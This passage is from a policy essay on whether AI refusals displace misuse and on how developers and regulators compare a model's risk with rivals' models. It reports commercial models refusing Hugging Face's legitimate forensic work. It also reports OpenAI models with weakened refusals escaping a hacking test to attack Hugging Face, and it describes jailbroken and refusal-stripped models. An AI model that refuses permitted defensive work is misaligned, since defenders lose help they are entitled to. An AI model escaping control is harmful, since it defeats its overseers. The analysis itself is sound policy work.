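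When crime did move, less moved on average than was prevented, though only 13 of the studies allowed that comparison. Later reviews came to similar conclusions. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, called displacement "far from inevitable" and thought nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. Evidence from 43 quasi-experimental studies of measures covering larger areas also suggests that displacement is uncommon.

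The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* recommends using these percentages only as a general guide. It explains that two reviewers recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. About half of the more than 200 existing evaluations did not look for either effect. Studies may also miss a burglar who moves to a distant town. Even so, the evidence should make us doubt that everyone a chatbot refuses will find another.

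Blocked misuse might move more readily between AI models than crime moves between streets, for several reasons. A burglar has to travel to a new area and learn its exits and risks, while a chatbot user may only need to open another chatbot in a new browser tab. Each burglar also has to make the move individually, whereas one programmer can switch all of a program's users to another model, as the chikungunya platform's developer did. Finally, the street studies mostly concern common crimes such as theft, where many offenders act on whatever opportunity they see. Someone who spends months planning a biological attack is likely to be more persistent.

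Other differences suggest that displacement is less likely with AI misuse than with burglary. A burglar who moves to the next street usually finds houses worth about as much, but an attacker who switches to the next-best AI model may find it too weak for the task. Running it may also take equipment and skill that most people lack. These obstacles will shrink if open-weight models keep improving, so a low rate of displacement measured now would not reliably predict the rate in two years.

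AI safeguards can have something like a diffusion of benefits too. Anthropic told the other AI companies involved how the dating-app operators were using their models, which should have helped those companies act. Someone Claude refuses may also assume that ChatGPT would refuse too, and not try it. These benefits can spread between closed models, but warning the developer of an open-weight model does nothing about copies people have already downloaded.

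Police can also count burglaries in the next street, because victims report them. Nobody keeps an equivalent count of misuse for downloaded models, so AI has no counterpart to the criminologists' percentages. Any figure for the share of refused users who switch to another model is still an assumption.

### Defenders switch too

The best-documented case of switching models after a refusal involves the victim of an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company wanted AI models to help it reconstruct the July break-in from its record of the attacker's actions. This meant submitting many real attack commands, and the commercial models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

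Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks, on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would normally expect. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive material in the records on the company's network, which would have been a good reason to use an open-weight model even if Claude had not refused.

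The attacker was a group of OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. Forrester notes that OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to measure their maximum ability. The victim thus faced stricter safeguards than the attacker did, which is what critics of refusals warn about. But no criminal had evaded a public model's safeguards or downloaded an unguarded model. The incident is strong evidence that refusals hinder defenders, but it provides little evidence about whether they stop attackers.

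Other defenders report similar trouble, though with less detail. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that the writer's team had an experience similar to Hugging Face's. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, claimed that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to handle (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He made the claim in a post arguing against limits on American models, so it needs independent confirmation.

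Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replied that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot, The Next Web reports. Papadatos gives this as a reason not to release dangerous abilities openly. It is also a reason to worry about strict refusals, because the hospital is less able than the gang to find another model if one refuses.

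Timing makes this worse, because an attacker can spend weeks setting up an open-weight model before doing anything a victim would notice, while the victim starts only after detecting the attack. Hugging Face had the staff and servers to switch models in the middle of an incident, but very few organisations do, and it now advises others to choose and test their own model beforehand. A refusal can therefore delay an unprepared defender by hours while the intruder is still inside the network, even when it doesn't slow a prepared attacker.

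The net effect of strict refusals depends on what alternative models can do. Where open-weight models are already good enough, refusing everyone mainly obstructs unskilled attackers and greatly hinders defenders. For the hardest kinds of hacking, refusals still hold back skilled attackers, but defenders have no substitute either.

Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A developer can instead check who defenders are and relax refusals for them. Similarly, Anthropic now thinks that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the strongest abilities in advanced biology. But checks take time, and a hospital that discovers an intruder on its network at night would need to have passed them already.

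## How developers use rivals' models as a baseline for risk

Nobody can count how many users turn to another model after a refusal, but developers can compare the models. Several companies now argue that a new model adds little risk because people can already get similar help elsewhere. Whether that is true, and whether it is a good reason to release the model, depends heavily on the baseline.

### The choice of baseline

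Companies measure marginal risk partly because absolute risk is hard to estimate. Williams and colleagues note that catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there is little evidence about how likely one is. A test can show much more directly that people do better with one tool than with another. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied this approach to open models in 2024, and Alaga and Chen distinguished between the possible baselines in 2025.

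Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 attempts at some attack would succeed with a developer's new model. This figure and the figures for the baselines are invented.

| Baseline | Successes at the baseline | Added by the new model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 42 | 525% |
| The best models of 2023 | 10 | 40 | 400% |
| The developer's last model | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| A rival's current model | 49 | 1 | 2% |

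The developer could truthfully tell a parliament that its model makes attacks five times as likely to succeed as in 2023, or that it raises the success rate by 2%.

The baselines suit different decisions. A government deciding how much to spend on defences needs one of the first two, because it has to cope with the whole increase in risk. A developer deciding whether to release one more model can reasonably compare it with rivals' models, since holding it back would not return risk to its 2023 level. The developer's own previous model is a natural baseline for an update, and AISI compared an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its predecessor. But if the predecessor was already dangerous, this comparison will make an equally dangerous successor look acceptable.

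Anthropic's trial of bioweapon planning compared people using Opus 4 without safeguards with people who had only the internet. If the internet group had also used a good open-weight model, the group would probably have scored higher, and the same Opus 4 would have looked less dangerous.

A developer that uses a rival's model as its baseline also has to consider that model's safeguards. The argument that a new model adds no risk holds only if the rival's model is about as capable and no better guarded.

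### What the companies' rules allow

A safety framework is a document in which a company sets out how it will manage the most serious risks from its models. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors. Anthropic was one of the six. The other five had these provisions at the time:

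| Company and version | What a rival's model can change | Conditions or key wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival's High or Critical model lacks comparable ones | Overall risk must not meaningfully rise; OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to validate this |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust its security levels if its model is no more capable than less secure public ones | "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" |
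| Meta, February 2025 | A model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without it | "uniquely enable" |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers a model's uplift beyond the tools people already have | "including currently available open-weights models" |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers uplift beyond existing tools, which might include other models | "other publicly available research or existing tools" |

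High and Critical are danger levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Before it can use the four conditions, OpenAI must also rigorously confirm that a rival has released a model at one of these levels without comparable safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, however, the company announced a rewrite of its safety rules, so the four conditions may change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two events that had added urgency to the company's safety work: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking.

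Despite their similar wording, these rules call for the comparison at different stages. OpenAI compares itself with rivals after its own model has crossed a danger threshold, so it has to admit that the model is dangerous and that it is lowering a safeguard. Meta makes the comparison part of the threshold. If a rival has an equally dangerous model, neither model is essential to the catastrophe, so Meta could classify its own as below critical and have no lowered safeguard to announce. Microsoft and Amazon also compare a model with existing tools while deciding how dangerous it is, although they do not require it to be the only route to harm. It is unclear how strictly Meta applies its test, but as written it seems the easiest of the five to abuse.

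Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some places would hold all five liable. A developer that drops a safeguard because of a rival might face a similar claim, and its earlier use of the safeguard would show that it had foreseen the danger.

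### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened this exception considerably. Version 2.2, from May 2025, allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In the same passage, which Williams and colleagues reproduce, the company also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

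Version 3.0 replaced this exception in February 2026, and version 3.4, from July, keeps the new structure. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which don't depend on what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its plans include keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. A much stricter security standard, meant to stop hostile states from stealing the weights, now appears only among the recommendations.

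Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the highest security standards also looked impossible for one company to meet, and the research organisation RAND considers the strictest of them "currently not possible" for anyone. Anthropic adds in the policy itself that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

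That last argument justifies continued development much better than it justifies weaker safeguards on a finished product. A company may fall behind in research if it pauses training, but it can continue its research while still refusing to help with pathogens. Anthropic's decision to keep ASL-3 unconditionally is consistent with this distinction.

The new policy also has rules for decisions that depend on rivals. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company adds little to the total. If it considers the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high, and goes ahead partly because competitors' models pose risks anyway, it must publish four further things:

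- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how much the comparison affected its decision
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the company's risk reports. If the comparison with rivals plays a "major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust is a separate body that can appoint some of the company's directors.

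These are real checks, but Anthropic has much discretion over when they apply. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means, so the person who would otherwise approve the report may also decide whether the comparison was important enough to need the board. The board still receives every report after approval and could object.

The phrase "systems such as ours" causes another problem. Anthropic may read it the way it used "absolute" risk in its February report, as if every developer were like itself. In that case, the danger from unguarded rivals might not count towards the high level of risk that triggers the extra analysis, and the analysis would be least likely to be done when it is most useful.

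Version 3.4 defines a baseline more carefully elsewhere. One threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. On that reading, a rival's release cannot bring Anthropic's model back under the threshold, although it could under Meta's definition. The release can affect only how Anthropic responds to a model it already counts as dangerous.

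### Commitments that depend on competitors

Appendix A of the policy contains promises that depend on what competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clearly leads its competitors, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay if it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and will delay until it can do so.

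The third promise also covers less advanced models. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but does not promise to delay anything.

None of this commits Anthropic to a delay when it is in a close race with a careless competitor, because it then has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover, but that is much weaker than a commitment. Yet a close race with a careless competitor is when a company is most likely to argue that its rival has made restraint pointless.

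GovAI's first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but it became more positive on closer reading. GovAI describes three options Anthropic had. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception for competitors, which would have given it an incentive to claim that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the commitment openly and published more about its risks, the option GovAI prefers.

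GovAI still has serious concerns. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and a report that admits high risk while defending a release will not cause the same reaction. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without copying the openness. GovAI also argues that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

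GovAI is probably right that an honest plan is better than a promise nobody expects the company to keep. But the change in the policy's starting point, which GovAI also describes, seems more worrying than its overall verdict implies. The old policy started from strong future safeguards, and Anthropic needed a reason to lower them. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, and Anthropic has to do more only if it has a clear lead or good evidence about competitors. Evidence about competitors is usually unclear, and under the new policy unclear evidence leaves the weaker safeguards in place.

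### The release of gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 are a good test of comparisons with rivals' models, because the company published much of its evidence. Since OpenAI could not add safeguards to the models or withdraw access after release, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make the larger one. It assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch.

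The researchers produced altered copies of the model that no longer refused harmful requests and were as good at biology or hacking as the team could make them. Based on these copies, OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that an attacker could not raise the model to the High level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models.

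For the first question, OpenAI compared the models with people as well as with o3, its own closed model, which it had already judged to be below High. The model card gives these results for four biology tests:

| Test | Human score | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology experiments that went wrong | 40% on average | All above 40% |
| Questions on unwritten laboratory knowledge | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' consensus | All above 63%, none above 80% |
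| 108 questions on errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert; 54% for the experts' consensus | All below 42% |
| 52 unpublished procedures, with three questions each | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | All below 36.4% |

How risky a model appears also depends on the human baseline. The altered gpt-oss looks worrying compared with the average person tested on virology, but much less so compared with an expert correcting a faulty procedure. OpenAI's conclusion that the model fell short of High relies on the harder tests and on the model scoring generally lower than o3.

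For hacking, this was enough without any comparison with competitors. The altered model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and no model could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but an intruder on a live network would probably get caught before finishing them.

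Rival models mattered more in biology, where the result was closer. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access. But on most of OpenAI's own tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored close to it.

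OpenAI did not give the rival models the same treatment, although it used jailbreaks to get past their refusals. The test therefore probably understated how much help an attacker could already get and overstated how much gpt-oss added. This bias against releasing the model makes OpenAI's conclusion more convincing.

The comparison also helped OpenAI by setting gpt-oss against the best rival on each test. No single rival did best on all of them, and the finding was that "one or more" existing models came close. This is fair if attackers know which model is best for each step and switch between them. An attacker who would use only one model gains more from gpt-oss than the test-by-test comparison suggests.

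The baseline also changed while OpenAI was working, which strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss without making the model any safer. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio generally found the altered gpt-oss better. Then other companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. According to OpenAI, both were competitive with the altered gpt-oss, which therefore no longer significantly advanced the state of the art.

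OpenAI also asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to review its methods. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. The decision to release the model seems reasonable for August 2025, mainly because the altered version stayed below OpenAI's danger level. If it had crossed that level, a nearly equal Chinese model would have been a much weaker reason to release it. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps.

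### The release of Inkling

Thinking Machines relied more heavily on comparison with rivals' models when it released the weights of Inkling in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that Inkling was not among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether the release would add "material incremental risk" beyond what existing open-weight models already posed, and concluded that this was unlikely.

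Thinking Machines ran its own tests on Inkling, studied how dangerous the model could become with further training, and brought in four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, which examined weapons and hacking. The company considers it "important but not sufficient" that a model does not advance the most dangerous abilities. It also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of adapting and running it, would make existing dangers more accessible.

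Ability alone is a weak basis for comparison, because a rival's model is a poor baseline if hardly anyone can run it. Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of specialised memory even when compressed, so it does little to make this ability available to people at home. A smaller model that offered a useful part of GLM-5.2's ability on ordinary computers could add real risk, even if it didn't beat GLM-5.2 on any test.

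Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares Inkling with five open-weight models and three closed ones. GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, scored 62.1% on a difficult test of software repair, while Inkling scored 54.3%. On a test of command-line work, GLM-5.2 scored 82.7% and Inkling 63.8%. The older Kimi K2.6 also beat Inkling on both tests, though Inkling did better on some tasks that involve using tools. In one safety test, Inkling resisted harmful requests better than the other open-weight models, scoring 78%, compared with 71.3% for GLM-5.2 and 36% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

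These results make the company's conclusion plausible, but the model card contains no scores for weapons or hacking, the abilities the conclusion is mostly about. Readers have to infer those abilities from general tests or trust the company. A year earlier, OpenAI published a good deal more about gpt-oss, a much weaker model.

The two releases also show how far the standard had moved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, gpt-oss scored 14.9% without tools in August 2025, and Inkling scored 29.7% less than a year later. The companies may have run the test differently, and it does not measure danger. Still, despite the difference in scores, each company concluded that its model added little to what was already available. Earlier releases had already relaxed the standard Inkling had to meet, since GLM-5.2 had scored 40.1%.

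Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's final training phase used data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models, so some of Inkling's ability came from the models in its baseline. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot distilled Claude, some of Kimi's ability may have come from a guarded closed model. Once an ability has spread to an open-weight model, it becomes part of the baseline, and the next developer can truthfully report that releasing another model with that ability adds nothing to the baseline.

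### Judging a rival's model

A developer that wants to lower its safeguards because of a rival has to show that the rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. As of October 2025, no company had explained in its framework how it would show this, according to Williams and colleagues.

Companies find it hard to judge their own models. Anthropic had full access to Opus 4 but could not tell whether the model had crossed the company's threshold, so it added safeguards. A company has weaker evidence about a competitor's model, and it would be strange to treat that evidence as a reason to remove safeguards. Developers' public claims can also mislead, as CAISI's private programming test of GLM-5.2 showed.

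The more rival models a developer assesses, the more likely it is to wrongly judge at least one of them dangerous. Suppose ten rival models are all below the danger threshold, and each assessment has a 5% chance of wrongly putting the model above it. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one rival looks dangerous is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A company that wants to relax its safeguards needs only one such result as a reason, and commercial pressure gives it a motive not to check that result too carefully.

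Safeguards are even harder to assess from outside, because a company may keep its monitoring secret or use a different method that works just as well. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because a competitor can test one directly and safely assume that its refusals will not stop a determined attacker. Developers could also test one another's closed models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but this requires cooperation, which may hurt the least careful company most.

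### The race to the bottom

If companies use the least careful competitor as their baseline, that competitor sets the standard for everyone. When one company drops an expensive safeguard and a second does the same to avoid a disadvantage, the others can cite both to justify dropping it too. Williams and colleagues consider such a race to weaker safeguards possible unless a government steps in.

Other industries usually compare themselves with safer examples. One principle used in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. An airline probably couldn't persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing to a competitor with more passenger deaths. Research on viruses is closer to the AI case, since allowing one more laboratory to study a virus may add little risk if several already do. But those laboratories work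 under strict public oversight.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would slow a race. If every company kept that promise, none could make its safeguards weaker than those of the least careful company, but all could still weaken them a long way towards that level. In the displacement example, a closed model blocked 95% of harmful attempts and an open-weight rival with h = 7 blocked none. Suppose the developer of the closed model lowers that model's block rate to 41%. The closed model is still far more protective than its rival, and attackers who can switch still prefer the open model, which gives them 7 in help as before. But attackers who cannot switch now get 5.9 instead of 0.5. If they make up 60% of all attackers, average help rises from 3.1 to 6.3.

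OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise would rule out this change. To apply the condition, OpenAI would need to know how many attackers can switch, which nobody has measured. It would also have to consider the other assumptions that Williams and colleagues question, such as whether attackers gain from combining models.

The argument from rivals also fails for harms that don't depend on an attacker choosing the most helpful model. If two models each independently have a 1% chance of escaping their developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%, so the second developer almost doubles the risk even though it is no more careless than the first.

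Some evidence suggests that companies copy each other's stronger safeguards. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies later added classifiers against biological weapons. A reputation for safety can also attract customers and staff. But a company gains most when people notice the difference, and the public is unlikely to notice a slightly weaker classifier. A race to the bottom is therefore more likely in safeguards that outsiders cannot easily observe.

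### The drifting baseline

Risk can also grow without any company weakening its safeguards. Suppose each new release adds 5% to the current level of risk, and every developer considers 5% acceptable. Ten releases would raise risk by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no developer accepted an increase of more than 5%. If each of the thirteen organisations with a safety framework released one such model, risk would rise by 89%.

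A developer using a fixed baseline would notice the problem early. Releases compared only with the latest rival would keep passing, however many there were. Measured against the original level, the second release brings the increase to just over 10% and the third to nearly 16%, so a developer with a 5% limit could not approve either.

The 5% is invented, and nobody can measure risk that precisely. If a new model is no more useful to attackers than one they can all already get, it adds no risk, however many such models are released. The drift needs real increases that developers consider too small to matter or cannot detect, and both seem likely. SecureBio's gap of 3 to 5 points between the altered gpt-oss and DeepSeek's model is a small increase of this kind. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their results have margins of error several points wide. A model two points more dangerous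 than its rival could therefore pass as equal, and so could another one two points above that.

Open weights make the drift hard to reverse. If a closed rival repairs its safeguards, the baseline can fall again, and a company that relaxed its own safeguards because of that rival can no longer cite it as a reason. With open weights, the baseline stays at least as high as the risk from the most dangerous model that people have downloaded. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep" and suggested that the industry might benefit from shared practices.

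### When a fixed baseline prevents no harm

The main reply to these objections is that holding to a fixed baseline can hurt legitimate users without preventing misuse. Suppose people can already download ten models that help with a certain attack, and an eleventh developer keeps an equally capable model closed because it would have been dangerous by the standards of 2023. Attackers who know about the other ten lose nothing, but the decision hurts researchers who wanted to study the model and companies that need to run it on their own machines, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 after the break-in.

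This reply is convincing where adequate open-weight models already exist and attackers can easily use them, as with some kinds of hacking. It is less convincing for biological weapons. Nobody knows whether existing open-weight models are good enough to help a novice succeed, so a developer that releases a slightly better one cannot be confident that the improvement makes no difference. The reply also justifies releasing a model's weights better than it justifies removing safeguards from a hosted model. Releasing weights has benefits that a closed model cannot provide, whereas blocking help with weapons barely inconveniences most customers if the developer can exempt legitimate researchers.

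Another point in favor of rival comparisons is that the better rules require openness. OpenAI must announce that it has lowered its safeguards, and Anthropic must acknowledge high absolute risk. This makes a secret race to the bottom harder and gives governments a warning they might not otherwise receive. But an announcement doesn't reduce risk by itself. OpenAI's rule also does little about drift, because a developer that adds 5% to the total risk without lowering any safeguard has nothing to announce. Anthropic's promise is better suited to drift because it applies to the total risk, however small the company's own share.

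A developer could use two baselines together. It might release a model only if the model adds no more than 5% to current risk and total risk stays no more than 20% above its level in a fixed year. If each release added 5%, the first three would pass and the fourth would fail, because 1.05⁴ is about 1.22. The fourth model's developer would have to hold it back even though it raised risk by the same 5% as each of the three before it, while a competitor that had accepted no such limit could release a similar model. OpenAI's treatment of gpt-oss was somewhat similar to this two-baseline approach, since the company checked the model against both a fixed danger level and rivals' models.

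## How governments treat risk from models outside a developer's control

One developer's limits on its own models do not stop a competitor from releasing a similar model, but a government can impose the same limits on every developer it regulates. Lawmakers then have to decide which models a law covers, what baseline to measure their risk against, and whether anyone must assess their combined risk.

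### Which models the EU covers

The European Union's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act ties this risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations qualifies. Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter said on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

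These rules still apply to models whose weights are released. The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if they pose systemic risk, as the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The final Code requires safeguards robust enough for the way a company releases its model, including against users who try to remove them through further training. This is a demanding standard for open weights because a skilled user can strip out refusal training. The company would probably have to show that the model's risk is acceptable without that training, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

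A weakness of the Act's definition is that the most advanced model of 2025 may be far behind the leading models by 2027 but will be no less dangerous. The presumption based on computing power should keep many older models within the rules, although the drafters doubted that the threshold would keep working well.

### The EU's baseline for safeguards

A company that follows the Code sorts each major risk into tiers, based mainly on what its model can do. Before release, it decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail. A rival's release does not change tiers defined this way, so they work like a fixed baseline. But each company writes its own tiers and only has to justify them.

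The Code leaves companies some room to compare their models with rivals' models. It suggests that they study the capabilities of other models on the market when they analyse a risk. It also describes the risk from weapons partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, but doesn't give a baseline for measuring the change. A company might therefore argue that an open-weight rival has already lowered the barriers and that its own model hardly changes them.

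Williams and colleagues found it unclear whether companies may use rivals as a baseline for safety measures. The Code's structure suggests that they may not, because the commitment on protecting weights from theft expressly allows a comparison with public models and the commitment on safeguards does not.

On the other hand, a company only has to make the risks "stemming from the model" acceptable. It could argue that harm an attacker might equally have caused with a rival's model does not stem from its own, much as each mine owner in the asbestos example could deny responsibility. This argument is flawed because it would allow five equally dangerous models to all be judged acceptable while attackers could use every one. The AI Office, the Commission body that receives companies' reports, could settle the question in the guidance that the drafters asked it to keep issuing.

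### Comparison with a safe model

The Code does let companies use another model as a baseline, but the other model has to be a safe one. A company can skip some of the required work, such as bringing in outside evaluators, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. It has to meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
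- The new model scores no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible errors and minor gains that add no material risk.
- No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment. The company must also know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. OpenAI's rule on competitors is almost the opposite, since it applies only when a rival's model is dangerous and poorly guarded, which would disqualify that model as a reference under the Code.

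The developer of a leading 2026 model could not get around the rules by comparing it with an old open-weight model such as DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, so it meets the condition on dates, and anyone can examine its weights. But the 2026 model would score far higher on the relevant tests. A small developer with a much weaker model is more likely to benefit from such a comparison, but that model also poses less risk.

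The allowance for minor gains could let the baseline drift. Suppose model B is slightly more capable than reference model A, and model C is slightly more capable than B. If the company has to compare C with A, it will see the combined increase. The Code seems to require this, because B skipped parts of the full assessment and so should not qualify as a reference. But a company might claim that B's shortened assessment was full enough, and then every new model could use the previous one as its baseline.

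Under the Code, if a reference model turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time if the capability lag is only four to seven months, and a company that had already released its model's weights could not withdraw them.

### Security when better weights are public

Companies that follow the Code must protect a model's weights from theft unless its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption is fairly sound because neither stolen nor downloaded weights come with classifiers or monitoring, so someone who can download a better model has little reason to steal a worse one. The company also does not need to judge the other model's safeguards, which is normally the hardest part of such a comparison.

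The Code's exemption for models inferior to a public one needs a clear definition of "inferior." If a general score were enough, Anthropic could have dropped the Code's security measures for Opus 4 in summer 2025, when Qwen3-235B scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index. A model can be worse on average but better at the one task an attacker cares about. The exemption would be much safer if a company had to show that the public model was more capable in each category of serious harm.

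Under the Code, a company deciding whether to release a model considers that model's risks, not the total risk from every company's models. But its report to the AI Office must also cover "material changes to the systemic risk landscape". Because the office receives these reports from many companies, it is better placed than any one developer to estimate the total.

### What counts as "elsewhere" in three American states

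California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most advanced models that define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. *California SB 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

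The definition excludes risk from information that people can get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". In this law, a foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. A model's instructions for making a toxin don't count towards catastrophic risk if a textbook contains the same instructions, but they do count if the only other source is another foundation model, such as GLM-5.3. A developer therefore cannot argue that its model's answers fall outside the definition because a rival's model gives similar ones.

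The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same exclusion, as does the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) that preceded the signed law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the final law kept the exceptions used in the other two states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the exclusion covers information that is "already publicly available" but doesn't mention foundation models. Someone who read only that summary could mistakenly think that because GLM-5.3 is free to download, the law doesn't cover any of its answers.

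It is unclear how the exclusion applies in some cases. If a person posts a model's answer on a website, a developer might argue that the website is now the source. A program that only designs proteins is probably not a foundation model, so information from it might count as available elsewhere. The exclusion also applies only to information, which matters for hacking because a model that breaks into a network on its own does more than provide information.

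New York's law still preserves a developer's right to argue that some other person or factor was responsible for a harm. After an attack in which someone used two models, each developer could blame the other's model. In the earlier example, an attack needed 8 units of help, and an open-weight model gave 7 and a guarded one added 2. It is hard to say whether the guarded model's 2 units were a material contribution, because the attack would have failed without them but they were less than a quarter of the help.

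The companies' own rules give them more room to lower safeguards. In all three states, large developers must write and follow a safety framework, but they largely decide what it contains. If OpenAI keeps its rule allowing it to lower safeguards because of a rival, doing so could be lawful, but the rule's conditions would be legally binding. If a large developer breaks its own framework, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. OpenAI would risk such a penalty if it lowered its safeguards without the public acknowledgment its framework requires.

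### Capable models below the states' threshold

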